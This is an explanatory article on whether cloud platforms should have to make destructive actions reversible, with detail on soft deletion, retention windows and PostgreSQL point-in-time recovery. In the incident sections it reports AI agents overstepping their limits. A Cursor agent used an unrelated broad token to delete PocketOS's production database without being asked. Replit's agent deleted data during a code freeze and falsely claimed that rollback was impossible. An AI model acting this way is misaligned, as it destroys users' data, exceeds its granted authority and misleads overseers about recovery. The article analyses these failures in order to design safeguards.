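# Should platforms that AI agents operate have to make destructive actions reversible?

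## How agents delete data, and what a reversibility requirement would ask

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, commands or programming interfaces. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but they directly edit files, change databases, and start or shut down rented servers. Much of this work happens on platforms, which here means services that hold data or resources and carry out the agent's requests, such as cloud hosts, database services or office suites.

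Since 2025 a number of users have reported that agents deleted databases or whole folders nobody had asked them to touch. Developers try to prevent this with written rules for the agent, approval steps and narrower access rights. A reversibility requirement would oblige platforms to keep destructive actions reversible for a set period, so that customers could undo what an agent had done. Whether it would help depends a good deal on where the lost data was stored and how, if at all, it was recovered.

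### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on, which was hosted by a cloud company called Railway. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which describes the following sequence.

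The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk attached to a running service, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token to do that, which is a string of characters that a program sends with a request in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it also gave authority over everything else in the account. The agent then sent Railway a single request with the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the identifier of the volume. The volume held the production database, which was gone nine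 seconds later.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a reply that the press widely quoted as a confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion request. The agent also cited a standing rule against destructive commands. As quoted, that rule covered commands in Git, a program that records versions of code, and read literally, it did not cover a call to a cloud host.

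The damage extended to people who did not use Railway themselves. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of the drivers. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the database he had restored.

### What reached Railway

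Railway gave its side on 29 April in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that the request carried a valid token and asked for a valid operation, so the company's programming interface (API) ran it at once, as it would for a customer's deployment script. Such scripts routinely delete resources, usually with no one present to answer a question, and nothing in this request marked it as a mistake.

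A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to restore it. Engineers call this soft deletion, in which the platform hides or disables an item on request but keeps it restorable until a later purge, or hard deletion. After the purge, the platform offers no way to restore the item. The time between the request and the purge is the reversal window. Railway's window for volumes was 48 hours in the dashboard, but its API had none until the company later extended the 48 hours to it. In a statement to Chandler (2026), published in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Railway spokeswoman Sarah Bedell called the agent's route a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point that lacked the delay.

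Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, including tokens for a single project or a single environment within it, though he concedes that the broadest was the easiest to create. Both accounts may be partly right, because most of Railway's levels restrict which projects a token can reach, while Crane wanted to restrict which operations it can perform. A token made for web domains, for example, could then never delete a disk. Either kind of limit would probably have stopped this call. A reversal window would have allowed the call but let Crane undo the deletion.

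Crane would have had nearly all of the 48 hours to reverse the deletion, because he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if a firm that closes for the weekend had lost its data on Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday afternoon, before its staff discovered the loss on Monday.

### The date, the backups and the recovery

Published accounts of the case contain several errors, some of which bear on whether the data was recoverable. One error is the date. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane, writing on a Saturday about "yesterday afternoon", refers to 23 April as the day before the incident. The deletion therefore happened on Friday 24 April, and he posted on the 25th. The *Railway API* entry in the AI Incident Database,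 a public register of such events, also gives the 24th.

The backups matter more. Crane reported that they had vanished with the volume, and he pointed to a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The trade press repeated his claim as fact, including Computing in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. So did a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

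Railway's account is different. Abdelwahab writes that the call set off a cascading delete, which also removes the records attached to the deleted item, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. Separately, Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any of their own. He does not specify which of these copies the restored data came from. He may also slightly understate the problem with the old design, since part of Railway's repair was to delay the deletion of the backups too, which suggests that something had been deleting them. Copies did survive, but Crane could not see or reach them, and for more than a day nobody at Railway could tell him whether recovery was possible. Bedell attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the case.

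On Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Some later reports missed it. Chandler wrote on 4 May that PocketOS recovered from a three-month-old backup, although the same article quotes Bedell saying that Railway restored the data. Crane used the old backup as a stopgap over the weekend. The "30-hour outage" in Computing and on the OECD's page seems to come from Crane's remark that more than 30 hours had passed by the time he wrote. It is not the time taken to reach either the stopgap or the full recovery.

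These restorations differ on two standard measures. The recovery point is how much recent data a restore loses, expressed as time. The recovery time is how long the system takes to become usable again. Crane's stopgap had a recovery point of three months and a recovery time of roughly a day. Railway's restoration took about three days and, if it was as complete as it appeared, lost almost no data.

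An ordinary backup schedule falls somewhere between the two. Many backups are snapshots, saved copies of the state of a disk, database or file tree at one moment. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with copies kept for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. A customer on the daily schedule can lose up to 24 hours of work in a restore, and one on the monthly schedule up to 30 days. These backups are off until the customer turns them on in the settings.

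### Other deletions

A similar incident happened before PocketOS, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a user of the coding platform Replit, had declared a code freeze and told its agent to change nothing. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one and it worked, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. An agent's claim that data is permanently lost is evidently unreliable.

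In the DataTalks.Club case, which Chandler summarises, the agent deleted data through a different tool. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of this online teaching community, was building a website that shared infrastructure with the club's course platform. He let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a written description. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to remove them, destroyed the production database. Grigorev later added backups in more places, daily tests of whether they restore, and deletion protection at the cloud host, Amazon Web Services (AWS), none of which changed the agent itself.

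In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but TechRadar outlined it in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, attributes the loss to links that make one folder appear in a second place. A clean-up script that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder can empty the real folder behind it. According to the French developers' site Developpez, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the faulty script itself, and the script also damaged the project's Git history, which would normally have been the first place to look for the missing files.

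In a milder case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his teaching files. Tom's Hardware reported the incident in November in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

One widely shared case from the same autumn should not be counted as an agent deletion. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, based on unnamed sources. They said that a production company had given an agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had erased the season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. A day later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) still attributed the deletion to an agent, although its subheading gave TV4's explanation of human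 error. By 19 October, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the show, that the backup had then failed, and that no AI was involved. TV4 is not a neutral party, but a named executive citing an investigation is stronger evidence than anonymous sources. The table includes the case for comparison, as a human deletion with no working backup.

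An asterisk marks a case for which the sources above relay the victim's account and no other.

| Case | Lost data | Platform or local disk | What brought it back | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025* | Production database | Platform | Replit's rollback function | No time given |
| DataTalks.Club, reported March 2026* | Production database of a course platform | Platform (AWS) | AWS, after Grigorev paid for faster support | Under 24 hours |
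| Windows project, September 2026* | 48,218 files; Git history damaged | Local disk | Not established | Not established |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (human error, according to TV4) | Edited second season | Production company's server | Nothing; editors are recutting the raw footage | Premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 |
| William Baude, November 2026* | A year of lecture notes and the current syllabus | Files with a copy on Dropbox, a storage platform | Dropbox | No time given |

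In each case where the data was recovered, a platform held a copy that the agent's command had not destroyed. That fits the idea behind a reversibility requirement, but the evidence is thin because the cases are few and most come from people with a grievance and an audience. Users who quickly undo a deletion seldom make the news, so press coverage probably overrepresents disasters. The cases also don't show how often agents delete data. The nearest figure Chandler offers comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, a category far wider than deletion.

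Agents have repeatedly deleted files on local disks. In August 2026 an agent wiped a developer's profile directory during a routine backup (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). In another case that month, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). When an agent deletes files on a user's own machine, it sends no request to a platform, so a duty on platforms would not apply. Such a duty could help only where a service such as Dropbox also holds the files.

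### What the requirement would ask

A reversibility requirement would give each destructive request a reversal window of length *W*, starting at the time *t* when the request takes effect. Until *t* + *W*, the platform would have to be able to restore the data or resource to its state just before *t*, whoever or whatever sent the request.

This wording requires a result but not a particular method. A platform could comply by using soft deletion, or by combining saved copies with a record of every later change. Daily snapshots alone would not be enough, because the proposal requires restoring the state immediately before the request, and last night's copy would not include today's work.

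The clause about the sender is needed because the token Railway received shows which account a request belongs to and what it may do, but not whether a person, a script or an agent is using it. A rule that applied only to agents would need a reliable way to recognise them, and a platform can't tell an agent using a stray token from the token's owner. People also delete things by mistake, as TV4 found.

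"Destructive request" has to cover more than commands with "delete" in their name, because other commands can also cause customers to lose data. In May 2026 a Railway customer who had accidentally replaced a database volume asked whether any copy remained (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told on the company's forum that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, but a volume the customer has wiped cannot. Another customer had run a command inside the database that removes a group of tables along with everything that depends on them (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Because the volume itself was still in place, the 48-hour period for restoring deleted volumes didn't help, and the customer had to ask Railway to look for a disaster backup like the ones described in its PocketOS post.

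Even a harmless-looking command can destroy data. Vanlightly describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, failed to create a folder, then moved a user's files one after another as if the folder existed, and lost them. That happened on a local machine, but a platform that lets customers move or overwrite files has the same problem. A workable rule would have to define destruction by its effect on stored data. It would still not cover actions with effects elsewhere, such as sending an email that somebody has already read, which restoring data cannot undo.

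The exact form also doesn't specify a recovery time. Railway turned out to have been able to restore PocketOS's data all weekend, but that gave its customer little comfort. A requirement could make platforms give customers their own undo control, or publish how quickly staff will restore data on request. Crane asked for published recovery times, confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, narrower tokens, and backups stored away from the original. He did not ask for a delay before deletion becomes final, although applying the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API would have covered his case.

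The remaining choice is whether customers may opt out. Under a default, every account starts with a reversal window, and a customer who wants immediate deletion can turn it off. This goes further than optional backups because it protects people who never thought about the question. But an agent might also change the setting. If the platform lets a token switch the window off, an agent with a token as broad as the one at PocketOS could do so while pursuing some other goal and then delete data immediately. Under a duty that customers cannot waive, the platform must keep deleted data recoverable for the whole window, whatever the account's settings. This prevents an agent from bypassing the window, but it also prevents customers from deleting data immediately when they have good reason to.

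## Soft deletion: how a delayed delete works and where it fails

Under soft deletion, an item is live, deleted or purged. A deletion request moves a live item to the deleted state, in which the platform blocks normal use. If somebody restores the item during the reversal window, it becomes live again. Otherwise the platform purges it, usually on a timer. Some platforms also let customers purge an item early with a second request, a purge call.

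### What happens to a deleted item

A delayed delete cuts off the customer's access before it destroys the data. On Google Cloud, customers can only list or restore a stored file in the deleted state. Similarly, an AWS encryption key awaiting deletion cannot encrypt or decrypt anything. A mistaken deletion can therefore take a service down at once even when all the data is safe. Such an outage can be useful because it shows that somebody still needs the item while the deletion can still be cancelled, and AWS suggests setting an alarm for attempts to use a key awaiting deletion. But the warning can come late, because some services keep working until they next need the key. If the key has a public half, anyone who holds that half can also go on encrypting messages, which nobody will be able to read unless the owner cancels the deletion.

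Providers differ in how they bill for deleted data. Google bills soft-deleted objects at the same rate as live ones, as Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains, but deleting a whole project, the unit that groups a customer's resources, disconnects its billing account. Microsoft generally charges nothing for deleted items in Azure Key Vault, its store for passwords and encryption keys. A deleted item can count towards a usage limit even if it costs nothing. On Railway's forum, the user ddsna found that deleted volumes still counted towards a limit of ten, and the customer who posted *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* could not set up a service again because its old volume was taking up the space.

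Soft deletion can cause problems when a customer wants to reuse a deleted item's name. Microsoft reserves the name of a deleted key vault until the recovery window ends. This prevents a new vault from taking the name of one that might be restored, but a script that deletes a vault and immediately recreates it will fail. Google lets customers create a new object under the old name. Restoring the old object may then replace the new one, which becomes soft-deleted.

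Restoring an item doesn't always restore what depended on it. A recovered key vault lacks its role assignments, the records of who may use it. A Google bucket restored from the command line comes back empty, and the customer has to restore the objects separately. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, owners of a restored project must reconnect billing by hand, and its services can take up to 36 hours to work fully. One owner reported in *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted"* (2026) that a restored project kept serving traffic but could not deploy anything new in one region, because part of Google's system still treated the project as deleted.

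Soft deletion also needs a rule for background jobs. AWS stops rotating a key that is awaiting deletion, and Google's automatic clean-up rules leave soft-deleted objects alone. Roboflow hosts image-recognition models, and its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes how deleting a project cancels its running training jobs. A restore brings back the project, though presumably not the interrupted run. A background job can also delete a restored resource again. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, the Railway customer aqlong described a clean-up routine in the staging environment that shared a token with production. The routine deleted the production project because the staging database did not list it, and the same project had already needed restoring that morning.

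After a purge, some data may still exist. Google Cloud (2024) commits to removing customer data within about 180 days of a request. That includes up to 30 days of internal recovery time, about two months to clear the active systems, and up to six months in all for backups to expire. For most of this period, the customer has no right or means to recover anything. PocketOS recovered its database from leftover copies of this kind, which Railway's staff had to find.

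### Marks, bins, versions and timers

In a database, the simplest form of soft deletion is an extra column, often named deleted_at. To delete a customer's record, the application writes the current time into that column and then leaves the marked row out of every search. Clearing the column restores the record. This only covers deletions made through the application, so an agent with direct access to the database can still run a real delete command. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* shows how rules inside the database can mark the row when a delete command runs, instead of removing it, but dropping the whole table still removes every row.

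A recycle bin moves deleted items to a separate place. Grafana Labs' *Restore Deleted Dashboards* (2026) describes one that keeps deleted monitoring dashboards for up to 12 months and holds up to 1,000 per organisation. Once full, the bin removes the oldest entries, even if they were deleted recently. An agent that deleted 1,500 dashboards in a loop would push out the first 500 before it finished, even if the bin started empty. Roboflow keeps its trash for 30 days and allows permanent deletion only from its web page, so an agent limited to the API cannot empty the trash, although one that operates a browser might be able to. Recycle bins like these can't reverse bad edits, because edited items never enter them.

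Keeping old versions protects against edits as well as deletions. If a customer turns on versioning in S3, AWS's object storage, it keeps the old copy whenever someone overwrites an object. An ordinary delete request then only places a marker on top of the saved versions, and removing the marker restores the object. But AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that a delete request naming a particular version removes that version permanently. Versioning also has to be on before the mistake. In an example from the course notes in KodeKloud's *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, a student uploads a second version of a file with versioning off and loses the first. If versioning is later suspended, a delete request permanently removes any object that has no version number, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*.

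Finally, a platform can delay the deletion of a whole resource, such as a volume, a key or a project. This keeps the contents from being lost with the resource, but it doesn't undo changes made inside it, so Railway's 48-hour delay did not help the customer who had removed tables from a database while the volume stayed in place.

### Windows on current platforms

The table lists the windows that providers describe in their own documentation. The last column covers items that are already soft-deleted.

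| Item | Window | On by default | Can the customer turn it off? | Can a request cut it short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption keys | 7–30 days; 30 unless the customer chooses otherwise | Yes | No | No |
| AWS object storage (versioning) | No fixed end | No | Yes, by suspending it | Yes, by naming the version |
| Google Cloud object storage | 7–90 days; default 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Azure Key Vault | 7–90 days; default 90 | Yes | No | Yes, unless the customer has turned on purge protection |
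| Google Cloud projects | 30 days | Yes | No such setting described | No purge call described, but storage inside may go sooner |
| Railway volumes | 48 hours | Yes | No such setting described | No |
| Railway projects, deleted in the dashboard | 48 hours | Yes | No such setting described | Yes, by a forced delete, as launched in 2025 |

AWS's rule for keys is the strictest. Its reference page *ScheduleKeyDeletion* sets a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, so even an administrator's token cannot delete a key immediately. Customers who supplied their own key material can delete that material separately, but they must import it again to restore it. AWS presumably requires the wait, despite the inconvenience, because losing one key can make a lot of data unreadable.

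Microsoft made soft deletion mandatory for key vaults in stages, and the security company Trend Micro dates the end of the opt-out to February 2025. During the retention window, anyone with the right to purge, which subscription owners have, can still permanently delete a vault with one more request. Purge protection prevents this until the window ends, but it is off by default. Separating the right to delete from the right to purge helps when an agent's token has limited permissions, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the token carried the owner's full authority.

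Google's object storage has a different weakness, because a customer can set the window to zero. The change takes effect within about 30 seconds, though it does not affect objects that are already soft-deleted. An agent told to reduce the bill might make this change without any malicious intent, because Google offers automated recommendations, based on cost, on whether to disable soft deletion. Intermediaries can also make the decision for their customers. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other firms, turned soft deletion off for the Google buckets on its platform, calling it unnecessary there and an added expense.

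Some providers have no window at all. Akamai's *Delete a volume* tells customers that the deletion cannot be undone.

The length printed in the documentation can therefore be misleading. What protects a customer is the fastest route to a purge. Suppose a credential permits a set *R* of request sequences, each of which takes an item from live to purged in time *T*(*r*). The effective window is then

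*W*<sub>eff</sub> = min *T*(*r*), taken over every *r* in *R*.

The effective window for an AWS key is 7 days, because an agent can choose that minimum. For an object in Google's storage, it is about 30 seconds if the agent can change the bucket's settings and at least 7 days otherwise. It is practically zero for the owner of a key vault without purge protection, and for anyone allowed to delete versions of a versioned S3 object. It was also practically zero for Railway's volumes before April 2026, because the API deleted them immediately, even though the dashboard delayed deletion by 48 hours.

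### Railway's redesign

Railway introduced delayed deletion one interface at a time. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced a 48-hour hold on deleted projects, after many customers had begged for the return of projects they had deleted by mistake. Deleting a volume remained final until Railway (2025) extended the hold to volumes that August.

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how a volume is deleted. When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, the server first checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up. A background process then writes the planned purge time into the volume's record, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If someone cancels in that time, the process clears the purge time and restores the volume. Otherwise, another process detaches the volume from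 its services and tells the machine that holds it to destroy it, along with anything nested under it.

If the waiting process fails, the published code clears the purge time, so the volume survives. But an earlier step, which decides whether to start that process, deletes the volume immediately and irreversibly if the request lacks the user's identity, the number of the staged change or a flag asking for the delay. A safer design would delay the deletion unless something had established that immediate removal was right.

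New interfaces then appeared without the delay. In January 2026, Railway (2026) added a command for deleting projects from the terminal, in the same update as instructions for coding agents on using the platform. Railway said it wanted users to be able to do anything from the terminal that they could do in the dashboard, but the command didn't include the dashboard's delay. A customer who deleted a live project this way knew that the command skipped the trash, and asked on the forum, under the heading *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION*, whether Railway still had internal backups. The reply was that the deletion was permanent and Railway could not restore the project.

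The API had the same gap, and Railway's support staff knew of it before the PocketOS incident. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before that incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the volumeDelete request to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had chosen the one with the production data. An employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent. That warning was a single line in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, and an agent can send the request without reading it.

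Railway's *Changelog #0288* records a 48-hour delay for volume deletions through the API, added soon after the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab goes further, writing that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". A Railway employee contradicted this within weeks, telling inpacchi in May that deleting an environment was immediate and permanent, with no internal copy to restore from (*Can you restore a deleted environment?*).

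A more serious case followed on 18 June, described in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026). The user was clearing out empty duplicate projects from the command line and also deleted the live project, whose volume held the records of active merchants. Railway answered that deletions from the command line or API took effect at once and that only the dashboard had a window. That was out of date for volumes, but for whole projects it matched the documentation, where Railway called the command permanent. Yet Railway told users in notes inside the command-line program that same month that it schedules project deletions. It is unclear from these statements whether deleting a project from the command line has a window today, and a customer choosing a command in June could not have known either.

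A platform can avoid gaps in soft deletion by building the delay into the code that carries out deletions for all its interfaces. Deletions made through the dashboard, the API, the command line or the company's own agent would then start the same timer, as would those made through any interface added later. If developers build the delay into each interface separately, they have to remember it every time they add a new one.

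The timer must also cover the deleted item's contents and backups, because the customer can recover everything they need only until the first of those parts is permanently deleted. Keeping a volume for 48 hours is of limited use if its snapshots are deleted at once, since they may be the only way back to a state before some earlier damage. Google's projects have the same problem on a larger scale. A deleted project can be restored for 30 days, but soft-deleted storage inside it may be gone after 7, and buckets with soft deletion turned off may be gone immediately. Google's guidance is slightly inconsistent about buckets. According to its page on object storage, soft deletion cannot rescue them after the project is deleted, but according to its page on projects, they may survive for a time. Either way, a customer who restores the project on day 20 could get it back without its files.

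### Volumes that looked live, and one that looked lost

After Railway added a delay to API deletions, some customers thought deletion had stopped working. In the summer of 2026, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, listed five attempts to remove a volume that no longer belonged to any service. Railway's tools reported success each time, but the volume stayed in the list with the state "READY". The first attempt had scheduled the volume for deletion after the 48-hour delay. The customer withdrew the main complaint but noted that a message saying "queued for deletion" would have ended the search for a cause immediately. The dashboard added to the confusion because it shows volumes on the card of the service they belong to, so it had nowhere to show this one.

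That confusion could be dangerous with an agent, which may take a pending deletion for a failed one and move on to broader commands that could hit the wrong target. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) tried six ways to delete another such volume, including attaching it to a throwaway service and then deleting the service. The same project contained a live production volume with a similar name. The API therefore has to return the true state, with the purge date, to whoever sent the request.

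Restoring deleted volumes also went wrong. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer who had deleted a development database by mistake attached its volume to a service. The command reported success, but the files remained unreachable and the data was lost. Railway replied that a volume is frozen during the deletion window and that the emailed restoration link was the way to recover it. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 reported successfully reattaching a deleted production volume and bringing the website back online. However, the purge was still scheduled for 12 August and would have destroyed a database in active use unless an administrator used the emailed link. A restore should cancel the timer, and a purge should stop if the item is serving traffic.

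The emails also matter because somebody has to notice the deletion in time. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, gcerdas16 (2026) asked for help after the 48 hours had passed, and a Railway employee said the company kept no snapshots beyond that point. This is hard to reconcile with the disaster backups that Abdelwahab describes for every customer, unless those also expire quickly.

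Replacement is harder to recognise than deletion. After a service disruption in May 2026, siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that Railway's own agent had attached an empty volume in place of one holding 433 MiB of data. About a week later, staff replied that the data was still on the volume and that the disruption had corrupted the database's log, which the database needs to start. They did not say whether the agent had also attached an empty volume. The report therefore does not prove that an agent destroyed anything, and its title overstates what is known.

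Still, a delay that starts only with a delete request would not cover the sequence the customer described. Nobody would have requested a deletion, so no timer would start and no email would go out, but the application would be left with an empty disk. The old volume would remain detached until someone deleted it. Overwriting a file or wiping a disk is worse, because no separate copy of the old contents remains. To cover these cases, a platform has to save the earlier state before it replaces, overwrites or wipes anything. Google's object storage does this by default for overwritten objects, so it is feasible at least for whole files.

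### The case against marking rows

Many engineers dislike soft deletion, and their best-known case against it is Brandur Leach's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* (2022). Leach objects to marking deleted rows with a deleted_at column because every query in the application must then include a condition that excludes them. If a programmer forgets the condition, the application shows people data that is supposed to be gone. Some libraries add it automatically, but an operator who queries the database directly is then even more likely to overlook it.

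Brandur's next complaint concerns foreign keys, the links by which a database stops one record from referring to another that does not exist. Normally the database blocks the deletion of a customer who still has invoices. If the application only marks the customer as deleted, the row is still there, so the database allows the change and the invoices stay active without an active customer. The links also complicate purging old rows, since the purge has to remove dependent records as well. Brandur wrote a query for this that spanned 30 tables. If a colleague adds a table and forgets to update the query, it may not start failing until a year later, when the first affected rows reach the purge date.

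Soft deletion can also interfere with uniqueness rules. If no two accounts may share an email address, a returning user cannot sign up again with the same address while their old account is only marked as deleted. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* notes that developers must rewrite such rules to ignore deleted rows, and must then decide what to do when a restored row conflicts with a newer one. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can enforce uniqueness among live rows only, but developers must still decide how to handle conflicts when a row is restored.

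Brandur's last argument is that hardly anyone restores deleted records. He had worked with soft deletion at three companies, including the app host Heroku and the payments firm Stripe, and in more than ten years knew of no one who had used it to undelete a record. A former Stripe colleague later corrected him, saying that staff there had occasionally restored customer records, though the company discouraged it. Brandur recommends copying deleted rows into a separate table, where they do not interfere with live queries and are easy to purge by age. The database makes the copy automatically on each deletion, and some months after switching to this arrangement he reported no problems. He keeps the copies so that people can look things up, and does not expect anyone to restore records from them.

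Much of this is persuasive for rows in an application's own database, and it would be a mistake to require every developer to add a deleted_at column. But it applies only partly to whole resources. A cloud host can enforce the deleted state in one place for all customers, so developers don't have to remember to check for it in thousands of separate queries. A platform can also miss this check, as Railway's volume list shows, but it has far fewer places where the check is needed. Key vaults avoid name conflicts by reserving names. Dependent items remain a problem, as the missing role assignments and the projects without billing show.

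The argument that restores are too rare to justify soft deletion is even weaker for whole resources. Brandur was counting restores by a company's own staff, who usually had to work out the procedure by hand. Railway's customers asked for lost projects back so often that the company built them an undo button. Neither these requests nor the documentation above shows what share of deletions customers reverse. But restoring a single production database can justify many recovery windows that go unused, just as backups are worth keeping even if they are rarely needed.

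One of Brandur's examples concerns a whole resource, an app on Heroku. A couple of times, important users deleted an app by accident. Heroku had the data and could in theory have reversed the other effects of the deletion, but nobody had ever done so, and its engineers decided not to try it for the first time in an emergency. Instead, they created a new app and helped the user copy the settings and retained data into it. A platform could avoid relying on an untested restore by routinely deleting and restoring test resources, along with their permissions, billing and connected services, so that its staff know before an emergency which parts fail to come back.

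## Point-in-time recovery: rebuilding a database as it was before the mistake

Point-in-time recovery covers the case that Railway's delayed delete did not, in which a customer lost tables but the database itself remained. An administrator picks a moment before the mistake, and the database software uses an earlier full copy and a log of later changes to rebuild the data as it was at that moment.

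### Copying the database and replaying its log

PostgreSQL already records every change to its files in a write-ahead log, so that after a crash it can repeat the most recent changes and return to a consistent state. It normally recycles old log files, but point-in-time recovery depends on saving them. Interdb.jp's *Online Backup and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* dates this feature to a 2005 release. The procedure below follows PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, except that it uses a new server instead of reusing the old one.

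1. Start archiving the log. The database fills one log file after another, usually of 16 MB each, and a small program copies each finished file to separate storage.
2. Take a full copy, or base backup. The database can keep running. Files will change during the copying, so the copy is inconsistent, but replaying the log corrects that.
3. After a mistake, choose the moment to return to.
4. Load the latest full copy that was complete before that moment onto a new server.
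5. Replay the archived log, and stop at the chosen moment.
6. Inspect the result while ordinary users are still locked out.
7. Point the application at the new server.

The stopping point matters because the log also contains the mistaken command, and a server that replayed everything would delete the tables again. An administrator can specify the stopping point by time, by a label saved earlier or by transaction number, although PostgreSQL's developers warn that no tool reliably identifies the right transaction. An agent's record of its commands may show the time to the second. If several commands caused the damage, the replay should stop before the first of them, which may not be the one people noticed.

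Someone who restores a database to the wrong time can try again. PostgreSQL records the changes made after each recovery on a new "timeline", so they don't overwrite the original history. If someone restores to 5:14 on Tuesday afternoon and then finds that Wednesday morning would have been better, they can still restore to that point, provided the archive is intact.

Recovery requires an unbroken series of log files from the start of the full copy onwards, and it stops at the first corrupted entry. To offer a seven-day reversal window, a platform must therefore keep at least one full copy that is more than seven days old, along with all the log files since then. Settings that administrators edit in configuration files are not in the log and need their own backup. This method also restores everything on a PostgreSQL server together, so it cannot restore just one table or one customer's rows.

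### How long a recovery takes

Two terms account for most of the machine time. If the database has size *S*, the storage delivers it at speed *b*, the last full copy is *L* hours old at the chosen moment, and the server replays the log *k* times as fast as the original activity, then

*T* = *S*/*b* + *L*/*k*.

Recovering a 500 GB database takes a little over three hours if the full copy is 12 hours old, data copies at 200 MB per second and the log replays at five times real time. Copying takes about 42 minutes and replaying about 2.4 hours. These speeds are only illustrative. A quiet database generates little log to replay, and a busy one may replay much more slowly.

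Replay makes up more than three quarters of that total. Doubling the copying speed would save 21 minutes, but starting from a full copy taken six hours later would save 72. So frequent snapshots shorten recovery, as long as the platform can start replay from them.

| Age of the last full copy | Copying | Replaying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 42 min | 4 h 48 min | 5 h 30 min |
| 12 hours | 42 min | 2 h 24 min | 3 h 6 min |
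| 6 hours | 42 min | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 54 min |
| 1 hour | 42 min | 12 min | 54 min |

When the snapshot is less than about three and a half hours old, copying it takes longer than replaying the log, so taking snapshots even more often saves little time. For a database ten times the size, copying alone would take about seven hours.

Incremental backups hold only the blocks that have changed since an earlier backup, so frequent copies take less storage. But restoring from one requires the whole chain of backups back to the last full one, and PostgreSQL does not track which backups are still needed. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the hypothetical example of a three-year-old full backup followed by daily increments. Restoring it would require more than 1,000 interdependent backups, any of which might fail.

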